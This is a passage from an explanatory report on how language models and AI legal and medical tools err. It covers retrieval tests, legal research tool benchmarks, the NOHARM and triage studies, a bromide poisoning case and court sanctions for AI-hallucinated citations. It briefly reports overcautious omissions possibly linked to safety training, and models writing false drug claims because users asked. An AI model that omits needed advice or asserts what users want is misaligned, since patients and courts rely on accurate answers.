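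Overall, retrieval made the answers slightly worse. The experts judged 68 percent of GPT-4o's answers factual without retrieval and 62 percent with it. Llama's share fell from 39.5 to 38.5 percent. On a set of 308 exam questions, GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed, while Llama's fell from 49.4 to 45.8 percent.

The results for individual facts help explain why. When the search missed a required fact, Llama included that fact 39.4 percent of the time, down from 46.7 percent without retrieval. The retrieved passages evidently led the model to omit some facts it could have supplied from its training. When the search found a required fact and GPT-4o cited the passage containing it, the answer included the fact 66.8 percent of the time, up only slightly from 63.7 percent without retrieval.

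So GPT-4o left out a third of the required facts even when it cited a passage that contained them. Missing knowledge can't explain these omissions, since the facts were in the prompt. But they aren't clearly reasoning failures either, because a model can leave a fact out of a short answer without drawing a wrong conclusion.

Kim, Sohn and colleagues then tried to improve the search. They had the model write a rationale first, used it to refine the query, and trained a filter to remove irrelevant passages. This beat ordinary retrieval for all nine models, but the two strongest still scored no higher than they did without retrieval. For GPT-5.4, ordinary retrieval lowered accuracy by 2.6 points on exam questions and 5 points on published clinical cases. With the improved search, it came within a point of its unaided score on both.

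Lee and colleagues, by contrast, found that retrieval raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by 26 points. The questions probably explain the difference. Exams mostly cover established medicine, which strong models have largely learned. Lee and colleagues chose rare cases and searched a collection that was certain to contain the right report. Retrieval helps most when the model lacks a fact and the collection has it. If the model has already learned the fact, extra passages can only worsen its answer or provide sources to cite.

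### The Stanford test of legal research tools

Legal publishers made especially bold claims about retrieval. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations, and Casetext said its product did not make up facts. In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, tested three tools: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI.

They prepared 202 queries and registered them publicly before running the tests, so they couldn't select questions that the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, 70 concerned particular jurisdictions or changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

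They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or cited a source that didn't support the claim, so an answer could count even if every case it cited was real. When they asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI cited a real case that another judge had decided. LexisNexis's promise about citations could still be true in a narrow sense, because the link led to a real document. They counted an answer as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no sources for its main claims.

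For each hallucination, the researchers compared the answer with the retrieved documents and recorded the likely causes. An answer could have more than one:

| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Incomplete answers | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated answers | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| *Causes, as a share of hallucinated answers* | | | |
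| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreement with a false premise | 6% | 0% | 3% |

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without retrieval. But the main cause of the remaining errors differed by tool, though all three used the same general method. Reasoning errors contributed to wrong answers on about 20 percent of all queries for Westlaw and 5 percent for Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219, which gave it more opportunities to make a mistake.

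"Reasoning error" is a loose category here because it includes simple factual mistakes. According to one Westlaw answer, a court had recognised users' rights to the digital content they created in the game Second Life. The cited passage described an announcement by the defendant, which the model had misattributed to the court. Some of the retrieval failures also involved reasoning. To find the right documents about the plane crash, the tool first had to work out that the case was about negligence.

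Citations of inapplicable authority are just as hard to classify. Lexis+ AI described a California rule on searching cars as good law and cited the judgment that had overturned it. The model may have failed to use the passage overturning the rule, or it may never have received that passage. The researchers could see which documents each tool retrieved but not which excerpts the model received.

### Later tests of legal tools

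These error rates describe earlier versions of the tools. LexisNexis renamed its product "Lexis+ with Protégé" in February 2026, according to its page *Lexis+ AI Legal Research Platform & AI Assistant*, and the models behind such tools have changed several times. Later tests covered other products and scored them differently, so they can't show how much the original three have improved.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) put 200 US legal research questions to three specialised legal tools and ChatGPT in July 2025. Lawyers and law librarians scored the legal tools at 78 to 81 percent for accuracy and ChatGPT, which could search the web, at 80 percent. All four scored higher overall than lawyers working without AI. However, the companies had agreed to take part and could withdraw before publication, and the questions specified which jurisdiction to search. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking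 report for legal research is out* noted that the market leaders did not take part.

A year later, retrieval still left many unsupported claims. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested four models with two search methods. On questions about the EU's data protection regulation, 20 percent of GPT-5's answers contained at least one unsupported or contradicted claim when it used a keyword search, compared with 36 percent when it used the other method.

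Narrowing the collection to relevant documents doesn't guarantee good answers either. In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), experienced defenders submitted 100 queries to NotebookLM, which could draw on a small set of relevant briefs. They found problems in 66 percent of the answers, including invented citations, missed legal nuances and irrelevant text.

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the hardest test so far. It gave 13 models from the first half of 2026 tools for searching the web and case law, and asked them 413 questions written by practising lawyers. An answer passed only if it met every criterion the lawyers considered necessary and all its cited sources checked out. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, gave passing answers to 42.9 percent of the questions with the tools and 8.7 percent without them.

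The share of errors that search removed depends on the scoring. Under all-or-nothing scoring, search removed a little over a third of Opus 4.8's failures. With partial credit, search raised the model's score from 63.0 to 85.4 percent, recovering about 60 percent of the missing marks. Some of that improvement comes from better citations, because many criteria require the answer to name a particular authority.

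More searching didn't produce better answers. Kimi K2.6 averaged 112 tool calls per question and passed only 15.5 percent, while Opus 4.8 averaged 29 calls. The pass rate was 20.4 percent on questions that required the model to reconcile several authorities and 29.9 percent on the rest. Questions about whether a rule was still in force, which had been difficult for the 2024 tools, were no harder than average. The scores don't show whether a model failed to find an authority or found it and misapplied it.

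### A reasoning model or a retrieval tool

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz and colleagues, 2025) compared the two remedies in a randomised trial of o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and Vincent AI, a retrieval tool for legal sources. In the trial, 127 law students at the universities of Michigan and Minnesota worked on six tasks, such as writing a legal memo, drafting a contract and analysing a complaint. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, according to Law Quadrangle (2025), the magazine of Michigan's law school.

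Vincent AI and o1-preview both significantly improved the quality of the students' work. o1-preview added depth to the legal analysis but also introduced some hallucinations. Students who used Vincent AI produced about as many hallucinations as students who used no AI.

One would expect this if reasoning and retrieval correct different errors. Retrieval can supply a precedent that the model never learned, and reasoning can improve the argument built on it. But the trial can't prove this explanation, because the two products also differed in their underlying models and instructions. And because the researchers assessed the students' finished work, the results partly reflect how well the students caught the tools' mistakes.

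The choice between the two is also less stark than it was, because the models in Legal Research Bench reason about what to search for next. *LRAS* suggests that this helps. On its hard questions, where models scored about 35 percent unaided, a single fixed search raised accuracy to 39.0 percent, and letting the model direct the search raised it to 49.2 percent.

### Which of the remaining errors are reasoning failures

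Studies that divide a retrieval system's errors by cause can reach opposite results. *Graph Topology Meets Energy-Driven Pathfinding* (2026) attributes 74.5 percent of 200 errors to searches that never found the evidence. *Chain-of-Memory* (2026) attributes 74.6 percent of 118 errors to reasoning after the search had succeeded. Both figures may be correct, because the share of errors blamed on reasoning depends on how often the search finds the evidence.

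Butler and Butler (2026), in *Legal RAG Bench*, demonstrate this with 100 questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. With search models from OpenAI and Google, their system found the key passage for 52 and 53 percent of the questions, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave correct answers to between 73 and 77 percent. With a third search model, it found the passage for 86 percent, and the same two models answered 93 and 95 percent correctly. A larger share of the few remaining errors then came from the language models, although these models hadn't become any worse. (Butler and Butler work for Isaacus, which makes the third search model.)

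The error rate when the evidence is in the prompt is therefore more informative than the share of errors attributed to reasoning. In Lee and colleagues' test, that rate was 10.2 percent for GPT-5.2, but some of those answers were hardly wrong. The researchers had another model sort the errors, and it classified more than 40 percent of GPT-5.2's as answering a different task from the one in the question. In one of these, a man was bleeding into his chest from a damaged artery. The expected answer was to arrange emergency angiography, which produces images of the blood vessels. The model's answer was marked wrong because it recommended a procedure to block the bleeding vessel as well as angiography.

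Other errors were more serious. A girl's heart artery had become blocked after a procedure, and her doctors had already examined it from the inside with an imaging probe. A model recommended repeating that examination, but the right answer was a CT scan. The model had the fact it needed and didn't use it, though it may have overlooked the earlier examination rather than reasoned badly about it.

Many errors that researchers classify as reasoning failures are failures to extract information from the text. *Chain-of-Memory* includes such failures in its reasoning category. In *TaSR-RAG* (2026), a third of the errors at the answering stage were extraction errors, often caused by abbreviations, date formats or answers that the text only implied.

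Reasoning failures are clearer when a model has to apply a text rather than find an answer in it. *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale* (2026) tested four frontier models on working out results under contracts. In 71 percent of the errors, the model failed to track which quantities depended on which others. Arithmetic mistakes averaged fewer than one per model. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that frontier models correctly applied one set of rules in all 43 scenarios but had trouble with exceptions to exceptions. Their mistakes could deny people something the rules allowed. These weaknesses may not last, since Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on another set of rules rose from 89.7 to 98.5 percent between March and April 2026.

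Models show the same weakness when they write full legal decisions. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4.1 with retrieval scored up to 88.4 percent on the knowledge test for Poland's public procurement appeal board. When models had to write rulings, examiners judged 72 percent of their factual content correct, but less than 40 percent of their legal reasoning.

The share of errors that remains therefore depends mainly on whether the document states the answer or only supplies the material for it. In Lee and colleagues' cases, where the report states the answer, about a quarter of GPT-5.2's errors remained. Of those, 40 percent answered a different task. Excluding them lowers the share to about one in seven, and some of the rest were misreadings or omissions. With contracts and nested exceptions, the text was supplied from the start, so supplying it again would correct nothing. Most of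 the errors there were failures to apply the text.

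## Medical use and the errors that harm patients

Every wrong answer on an exam counts the same, but mistakes in medical practice can range from harmless to fatal. Most of the professionals Kim and colleagues surveyed thought that hallucinations could harm patients. More recent studies have asked doctors to judge the possible consequences of following a model's advice. In one of the most detailed of these studies, most of the serious errors were omissions.

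### The NOHARM benchmark

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark based on written consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor describes a patient and asks a specialist for advice. The latest version, from 2026, has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties. For each case, the researchers listed actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a test, prescribing a drug or telling the patient when to come back. The lists contain 4,249 actions in all.

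Twenty-nine physicians, 23 of them specialists, rated the actions, with three scoring each action from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more means that the doctor should take the action, so leaving it out counts as a harm of omission. A score of 3 or less means that the doctor shouldn't take it, so recommending it counts as a harm of commission. A harm counts as severe if the action scored 1 or 9. If the three raters didn't all consider a harm severe, the researchers lowered its severity by one level.

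*No-Harm-Jury* (2026) tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, the answers contained potentially severe errors in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, and more than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. A doctor who did nothing would have risked severe harm in 37 percent of cases, so every system was better than no advice. The paper also cites an earlier study by Draelos and others in which four chatbots gave unsafe answers to between 5 and 13 percent of 222 patient questions.

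No doctor acted on the advice in NOHARM, so its rates describe potential harm. They also depend on a strict automated grader that matched each answer against the list of actions. The grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other, but it often counted an action as omitted when the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions involved counselling and follow-up, which could reasonably be left to the doctor who asked.

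One of the published cases contains an error of commission. A 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a serious reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, because the guidance is to stop after a reaction that severe. Gemini 2.5 Pro also called the reaction severe, but it advised going ahead with a slower infusion and preventive drugs, citing the patient's wishes and the lack of alternatives. Gemini may not have learned the guidance, or it may have given the patient's wishes too much weight. A researcher could test both explanations, because the response states both the bad advice and the reasons for it.

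### Why omissions are hard to classify

Omissions are hard to classify as knowledge or reasoning errors because there is no faulty statement to examine. NOHARM gives the simplified example of a patient with an uncomplicated urinary tract infection. A good answer includes a urine test, a standard antibiotic and an explanation of which symptoms should bring the patient back. If a model leaves out the explanation because it never learned the warning signs, it has a knowledge gap. If it would list them when asked directly, the omission could be a recall failure, or a reasoning failure in which the model wrongly concluded that this patient didn't need the advice. But the model may also have kept the answer short or left the advice to the doctor, in which case the omission reflects neither missing knowledge nor a wrong medical conclusion.

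Several of the NOHARM results suggest that missing knowledge isn't the main cause. A prompt that encouraged complete recommendations improved the general models' scores, so they could evidently have supplied some of what they left out. The benchmark also includes 1,000 variants of its cases, with changes that specialists judged irrelevant to the right advice. A model that orders the right test in one variant and omits it in another must have the relevant fact. All the models did worse on the variants, but the published comparison tracks the worst score as more variants are added. That score cannot rise, so it doesn't show how often models omitted something they had recommended before.

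The clinical search tools retrieve facts, but their instructions may also explain part of their low error rates. The prompt for complete answers made these tools worse, and the researchers think this is because the companies had already given them carefully tailored instructions. The low error rates are therefore not clear evidence that errors come from missing knowledge.

People also leave out things they have just been told. In a randomised study by the same researchers, 101 general physicians wrote plans for some of these patients. Those who consulted GPT-5.4 often omitted appropriate actions that it had suggested minutes earlier.

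Another possible cause is caution. *IatroBench* (2026) scored six models for harm by omission and by commission, and all six scored higher for omission. Its researchers had predicted this pattern for the two models they considered the most safety-trained, Claude Opus and GPT-5.2. Safety training can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 4 Maverick had by far the highest omission score. Claude Opus scored the answers, including its own.

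### Lists of possible diagnoses

Early in a case, a doctor draws up a list of possible causes, called the differential diagnosis, and decides which to test for. Leaving a disease off this list can be dangerous. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on differential diagnosis, using 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models received each case in stages and answered questions about possible diagnoses, tests, the final diagnosis and treatment.

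Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the study, reported in its statement *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* that all 21 models named the correct final diagnosis more than 90 percent of the time when they had full information, but failed on the differential diagnosis more than 80 percent of the time. The paper makes a slightly weaker claim, that failure rates on the differential often exceeded 80 percent.

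A list passed only if it included every correct option and no incorrect ones, so a list with one extra disease failed, as did a list with only one disease. Suppose a question has ten options and a model judges each one correctly 85 percent of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it will fail about 80 percent of such questions. The paper also reports a separate accuracy measure, which evidently gives partial credit. On that measure, accuracy was only about 21 points lower for the differential than for the final diagnosis.

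The test conditions also limited the models. Rao and colleagues tested them without web search or optional reasoning settings, to compare them in their basic form. Models designed to reason still did better, averaging 0.76 on a combined score for all stages, versus 0.67 for the others.

Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early, whereas a doctor would keep several possibilities open. The high scores on the final diagnosis partly support this conclusion. If a model names a disease at the end, it has stored that disease, so leaving it off the first list was probably a failure of recall or reasoning. However, the cases are public, and a model may have memorised some of the final diagnoses. Rao and colleagues also found that certain cases were hard for every developer's models, which they interpret as a broad weakness in reasoning, but a debatable answer key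 would produce the same pattern.

*Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* directly assigned causes to 928 wrong diagnoses for patients with gastrointestinal symptoms. Missing knowledge accounted for 19 percent of GPT-3.5's errors and 32 percent of Gemini 1.0 Pro's, but only 4 percent of GPT-4o's and none of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. In most of its errors, GPT-4o ignored important clues, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet more often misinterpreted them.

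These figures fit the view that knowledge gaps matter less in stronger models, but they probably understate such gaps. A model that never learned that a particular rash points to a rare disease would ignore the rash, and a reviewer could easily record the error as an overlooked clue rather than a knowledge gap.

### Errors in reading cancer notes

Teaching cases are tidier than real medical records. Kenaston, Ayub and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive bias in LLM reasoning compromises interpretation of clinical oncology notes*, gave GPT-4 doctors' notes on real cancer patients and asked it to find information, interpret it and recommend care. They developed a classification of errors from 600 answers about breast and pancreatic cancer, then applied it to 822 answers about prostate cancer:

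| Main class | Type | Specific errors |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Contextual incoherence | Misunderstanding the question, redundancy, hallucination |
| Comprehension | Semantic drift | Straying from the topic |
| Reasoning | False association | Factual error, anchoring on one piece of information, distortion caused by the layout of the notes |
| Reasoning | Missing step | Confirmation bias, premature closure, stark omission |

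GPT-4 made errors in 23.1 percent of its answers. Two annotators classified 85.4 percent of those errors as reasoning errors, so about 19.7 percent of all answers contained one. The annotators agreed closely on the labels.

Like Liu and colleagues' study of o1, this study has no category for missing knowledge, and it counts even factual errors as reasoning errors. In the breast and pancreatic notes, factual errors made up 22 percent of the specific errors. Most of these were probably misreadings, because the questions asked for information that was in the notes. A factual error in a treatment recommendation could instead mean that GPT-4 didn't know the guideline. The psychological labels are also imprecise. "Confirmation bias" meant that the model did not check whether the information suited the answer, whether or not it had favoured an earlier belief.

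Tasks that required harder reasoning didn't clearly produce more errors. When the task was only to find information in the prostate notes, the error rate was 20 to 27 percent, depending on the type of question. Recommendations were not significantly more error-prone after adjustment for other differences.

To connect the errors to harm, two clinicians rated 487 recommendations from 1 (inaccurate and possibly harmful) to 5 (accurate and acceptable in practice). Recommendations with reasoning errors scored much lower and departed more often from the US cancer guidelines. Confirmation bias, anchoring and stark omission had the strongest links to the lowest scores. Some of this association follows from the scale. Its two lowest ratings require an inaccurate answer and its two highest require an accurate one, so almost any error would lower the score. The ratings are therefore better evidence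 of which errors doctors consider dangerous than that bad reasoning does more harm than missing knowledge. The recommendations also came from GPT-4, which is several generations old.

### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

A model can also describe a danger correctly and then give advice that ignores it. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Within weeks, about 40 million people were using it daily, according to OpenAI figures cited in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) asked the chatbot how urgently patients needed care, with four possible answers ranging from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

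The researchers wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with symptoms only and another with test results or examination findings. They tested all 60 versions under 16 conditions that varied details such as the patient's race and whether a friend played down the symptoms. Of the 64 responses to clear emergencies, 33 recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

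Those 64 responses came from only two scenarios. One was a worsening asthma attack, which accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In a later check on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, all 128 of ChatGPT Health's responses were correct.

ChatGPT Health mentioned the danger in some of its explanations. In the asthma case, it described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor ventilation, then added that the "findings don't prove immediate respiratory failure" and that the patient could still speak in full sentences. If the explanation reflects what determined the advice, this is a reasoning failure, because the model identified the warning sign but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

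In the other case, the model correctly identified "early or mild DKA" (diabetic ketoacidosis) but recommended care outside hospital. Ramaswamy and colleagues say that even mild ketoacidosis is an emergency and suspect that the model confused it with ordinary high blood sugar. The model may therefore have lacked, or failed to recall, a fact about how to treat the condition.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) questioned whether all these answers were wrong. They gave the same cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in several formats. The table shows how often each system recommended less than immediate emergency care. The ChatGPT Health column combines totals from both papers, and the ranges reflect disagreement between two automated judges.

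| Case | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient's wording, free answer | Six models, patient's wording, one-letter answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma with test results | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 4–5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis with test results | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
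| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 6–9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

When the models answered freely, every response counted as an error still advised the patient to get care soon, usually the same day. For ketoacidosis without test results, the typical advice was to check blood sugar and ketones at once and go to the emergency department if these were high. The judges had to reduce that plan to one of four urgency levels and often chose the second highest.

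The physician who reviewed a sample of the answers also disagreed that the asthma patient needed the emergency department. That objection is strongest for the version with only symptoms, where most of the other models also recommended less urgent care. It is weaker for the version with test results, which must be the source of the remark about carbon dioxide. All six models chose the emergency department every time they saw the original prompt for that version, so ChatGPT Health's answer looks like a real error.

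In the paired versions, adding findings such as normal test results raised ChatGPT Health's accuracy from 34 to 95 percent for people who could safely stay at home. Much of its excessive caution therefore came from missing information about the patient. The extra findings didn't help in the emergencies, where the share of responses that recommended too little care rose from 47 to 56 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

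Ramaswamy and colleagues found a more worrying omission in conversations about suicide. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner for a US crisis line, but the banner appeared in only 4 of 14 versions of the scenarios. In one scenario, it appeared in all 16 responses when the case included no test results and in none of the 16 when it included normal results, although the risk of suicide was the same. The banner is part of the platform and appears below the model's answer, so a separate program may control it. If so, improving the model's medical knowledge or reasoning might not help.

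### The man poisoned by bromide

In each of these studies, the researchers knew exactly what the model had received and answered, but that record may be missing when a real patient is harmed. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department saying that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily.

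His blood test appeared to show too much chloride because large amounts of bromide can register as chloride in that test. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the upper end of the normal range. He had bromism, or bromide poisoning, which doctors often saw in the early twentieth century, when many medicines contained bromide. He recovered over three weeks in hospital.

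Once he had improved, he explained that he had decided to remove chloride from his diet after reading that table salt, which is sodium chloride, was bad for health. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. He said he had read in ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride. According to the case report, this substitution was probably meant for other purposes, such as cleaning.

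The poisoning is certain, but the conversation is known only from the man's account. His doctors never saw the chat log, so they couldn't tell whether he had mentioned food or whether ChatGPT had warned him. They inferred from the timing that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide. It also included a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Their test shows that he could have received a similar answer, but it can't confirm that he did.

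The likely cause depends on what he asked:

- If he asked only what could replace chloride, the answer may have been true, since bromide can replace it in some chemical uses. The missing fact was that he planned to eat it. This resembles the appeal in which the client left out the date of the judgment, and the model's error was an omission, because it neither asked about the purpose nor warned against eating bromide.
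- If he said that he wanted a substitute for table salt in food, the model had the context it needed. It then either didn't know that bromide is poisonous, failed to recall it, or recalled it and still recommended bromide.

The first explanation fits the evidence better because it matches the doctors' test and their view that the suggestion concerned some other use. Complete ignorance of bromide poisoning is less likely because the condition is well documented, but the case report doesn't record whether anyone asked ChatGPT if sodium bromide is safe to eat, which would have served as a paired probe.

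If the first explanation is right, more medical training text might not have helped, but asking about the purpose could have. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was working to train its products to prompt users to seek professional advice, according to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*. More recent models sometimes ask for missing details. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' test, 37 percent of the free answers included at least one direct question to the patient, and 60 percent made the advice to seek more urgent care depend on information the model didn't have.

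## Law and tax: invented sources and misapplied rules

Nobody could recover what ChatGPT had told the man who poisoned himself with bromide, but lawyers' mistakes leave a better record. A brief stays in the court's files, and it has to cite an authority, usually an earlier judgment, for what it says about the law. A search will show whether a model invented the case, but if the case is real and the court decided something else, only someone who reads the judgment will notice the error.

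Whether a model invents a case or misuses a real one is only a rough guide to whether the error came from missing knowledge or flawed reasoning. A model that invents a case has usually failed to produce a real one, either because it never learned one or because it couldn't recall it. A model that misstates a real case may have misread the judgment, or it may know the case only by name.

### Charlotin's database

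Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began collecting court decisions on AI hallucinations in April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had found 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. According to the database's page, *AI Hallucination Cases*, a case normally qualifies only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so an opponent's accusation isn't enough.

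Charlotin labels fabricated authorities, false quotations and misrepresented authorities separately. The entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, lists ten fabrications, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations. One lawyer had used ChatGPT to find precedents for a passenger's injury claim against an airline, and another had signed the brief without checking them. When the judge asked for copies of the judgments, they submitted text that ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

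Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters then in the database, or 42 percent, involved a real authority cited for something it doesn't support. One filing can contain several kinds of error, and many of the 933 probably contain invented cases too, so the other 58 percent isn't the share with invented cases.

### Why courts mostly see the errors that are easy to find

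A clerk can search for a case name in seconds, but a misused case is real and passes that search. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that it also passes KeyCite, a tool for checking the status of a case, and that a quick skim may confirm that it concerns a related area of law.

Suppose 1,000 briefs each contain an invented case and another 1,000 each misuse a real one. If opponents and judges notice half of the invented cases and a twentieth of the misused ones, court decisions will cover 500 invented cases and 50 misused ones. Invention would then look ten times as common in a database of those decisions, although the two errors were equally frequent. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so Charlotin's figures can't be corrected for them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) makes the same point about the legal databases' counts,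 which include only people who were caught and whose court reported it.

The 42 percent figure doesn't establish that courts find misused cases fairly often, because one invented case gives an opponent a reason to read everything else in the brief. A brief whose only fault is a misused precedent attracts less suspicion, and anyone who notices the fault may take it for ordinary bad lawyering.

Lawyers often make citation errors without AI. In *A Typology of Typos*, Sobel, Liu and Park (2026) examined millions of filings from 2015 to 2025 and found that roughly 6 percent of citations were defective in every year, including the years before chatbots. They detected no spike in invalid citations, but a real increase in invented cases could be too small to notice against that 6 percent. If AI had drafted one filing in 20 and invented 5 percent of the citations in it, the overall rate would have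 risen by only a quarter of a percentage point.

New cases in Charlotin's database fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better models and tools. That's plausible, although the counts for recent quarters may rise as more decisions come to light. The errors may also be changing. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court, which said in February that the problem now often appears as false quotations or false statements of law.

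In tests of the models themselves, newer models didn't always hallucinate fewer citations. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight ChatGPT models released from 2023 to 2025 and checked more than 8,000 citations. It counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or its name and reference number belonged to different cases. The rate was around 25 percent for early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23 percent for the best GPT-4o release of 2024, and 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1.

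Missing knowledge of obscure cases can't by itself explain why GPT-5.1 did worse. The newer models did cite more obscure cases than GPT-3.5, which kept to famous ones, but GPT-4o cited the most obscure cases of all and had the lowest error rate. The study also doesn't cover the models released in 2026, so it doesn't contradict Charlotin.

### How well software finds each kind of error

Software might find misused cases that are hard for people to find. The Princeton researchers planted five kinds of error in excerpts from real appeal briefs and added 300 statements that older models had made about what a case decided. They then gave GPT-5 a search program and up to 30 steps to find the errors in each excerpt.

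| Kind of error | Example | Share GPT-5 found |
|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | A volume number that leads nowhere | Over 80% |
| Name and reference belong to different cases | *Boone v. Vinson* with the reference for *Cinel v. Connick* | Over 80% |
| Wrong page | Page 511 instead of 514 | 52.8% |
| Altered quotation | "Resides" instead of "falls" | 95.2% |
| Misrepresented decision | A ruling on particular rules, restated as covering all private policies | 83.2% |

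GPT-5 found misrepresentations far more often than wrong page numbers, which doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that misrepresentation is the hardest error to detect. Wrong page numbers are hard to detect because page numbers often appear only in subscription databases, and about a fifth of the judgments the programs retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. Better reasoning wouldn't have helped much, because the checker lacked the information.

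The 83.2 percent also overstates how well GPT-5 detects errors. Of the 300 statements about what a case decided, 258 were false, so a checker that flagged every statement would have caught them all. Across the whole test, only 41 percent of the passages GPT-5 flagged contained a planted error. For Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, that share was 76 percent, but it found only 63 percent of the errors. A law firm would have to choose between a tool that raises many false alarms and one that misses many errors.

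### A corrected brief that was still wrong

*Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case about the advance payment of legal fees, shows how a misstatement can persist after someone has pointed it out. The plaintiffs' lawyer filed a brief on 22 January 2026. Five days later, the other side told the court that the brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions.

The next day the lawyer admitted using generative AI to revise the brief and filed a corrected version. According to Vice Chancellor Lori Will's order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* (2026), the lawyer had removed the quotation marks around false statements of law but left the statements in. In a further letter, the lawyer insisted that the cited authorities were real and supported the argument.

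One of them was *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a 2002 Delaware decision. The corrected brief cited it for the idea that people who run a company almost always have a financial interest in common with it. *Perconti* is a real case, so a database search would have found it. But it concerns the use of company money for personal benefit, and Will found that it doesn't contain the idea in the brief.

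*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyer had been using Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool, to draft and condense arguments. On 13 November, the court ordered the lawyer to pay a $2,500 sanction personally. It did not sanction the firm, which had a written policy on AI and had trained more than 200 employees. The plaintiffs had already won the fee dispute in February.

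The public record doesn't show why the tool misused *Perconti*, and the court didn't need to know. The tool may have had no access to the judgment and inferred its contents from its name and subject. It may have retrieved the judgment and misinterpreted it. Or it may have attached the closest real case to a sentence the lawyer wanted to keep, much as the models in Chen and colleagues' study wrote false claims about drugs because the user had asked for them.

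Two simple tests would help show whether the error came from missing knowledge or flawed reasoning. The first is to ask the tool what the court decided in *Perconti*, without mentioning the brief. If it answers correctly, it had the fact and failed to use it. The second is to give it the full judgment and ask whether the judgment supports the sentence. If it still answers yes, missing knowledge can't be the cause.

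The law firm article *Use of AI hallucinated cases results in 100K in penalties* reports the same half-correction in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, where a lawyer's revised filing also dropped quotation marks but kept the false statements of law. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $15,500 for 15 non-existent cases and eight fabricated quotations.

### Choosing a holding when the right one is missing

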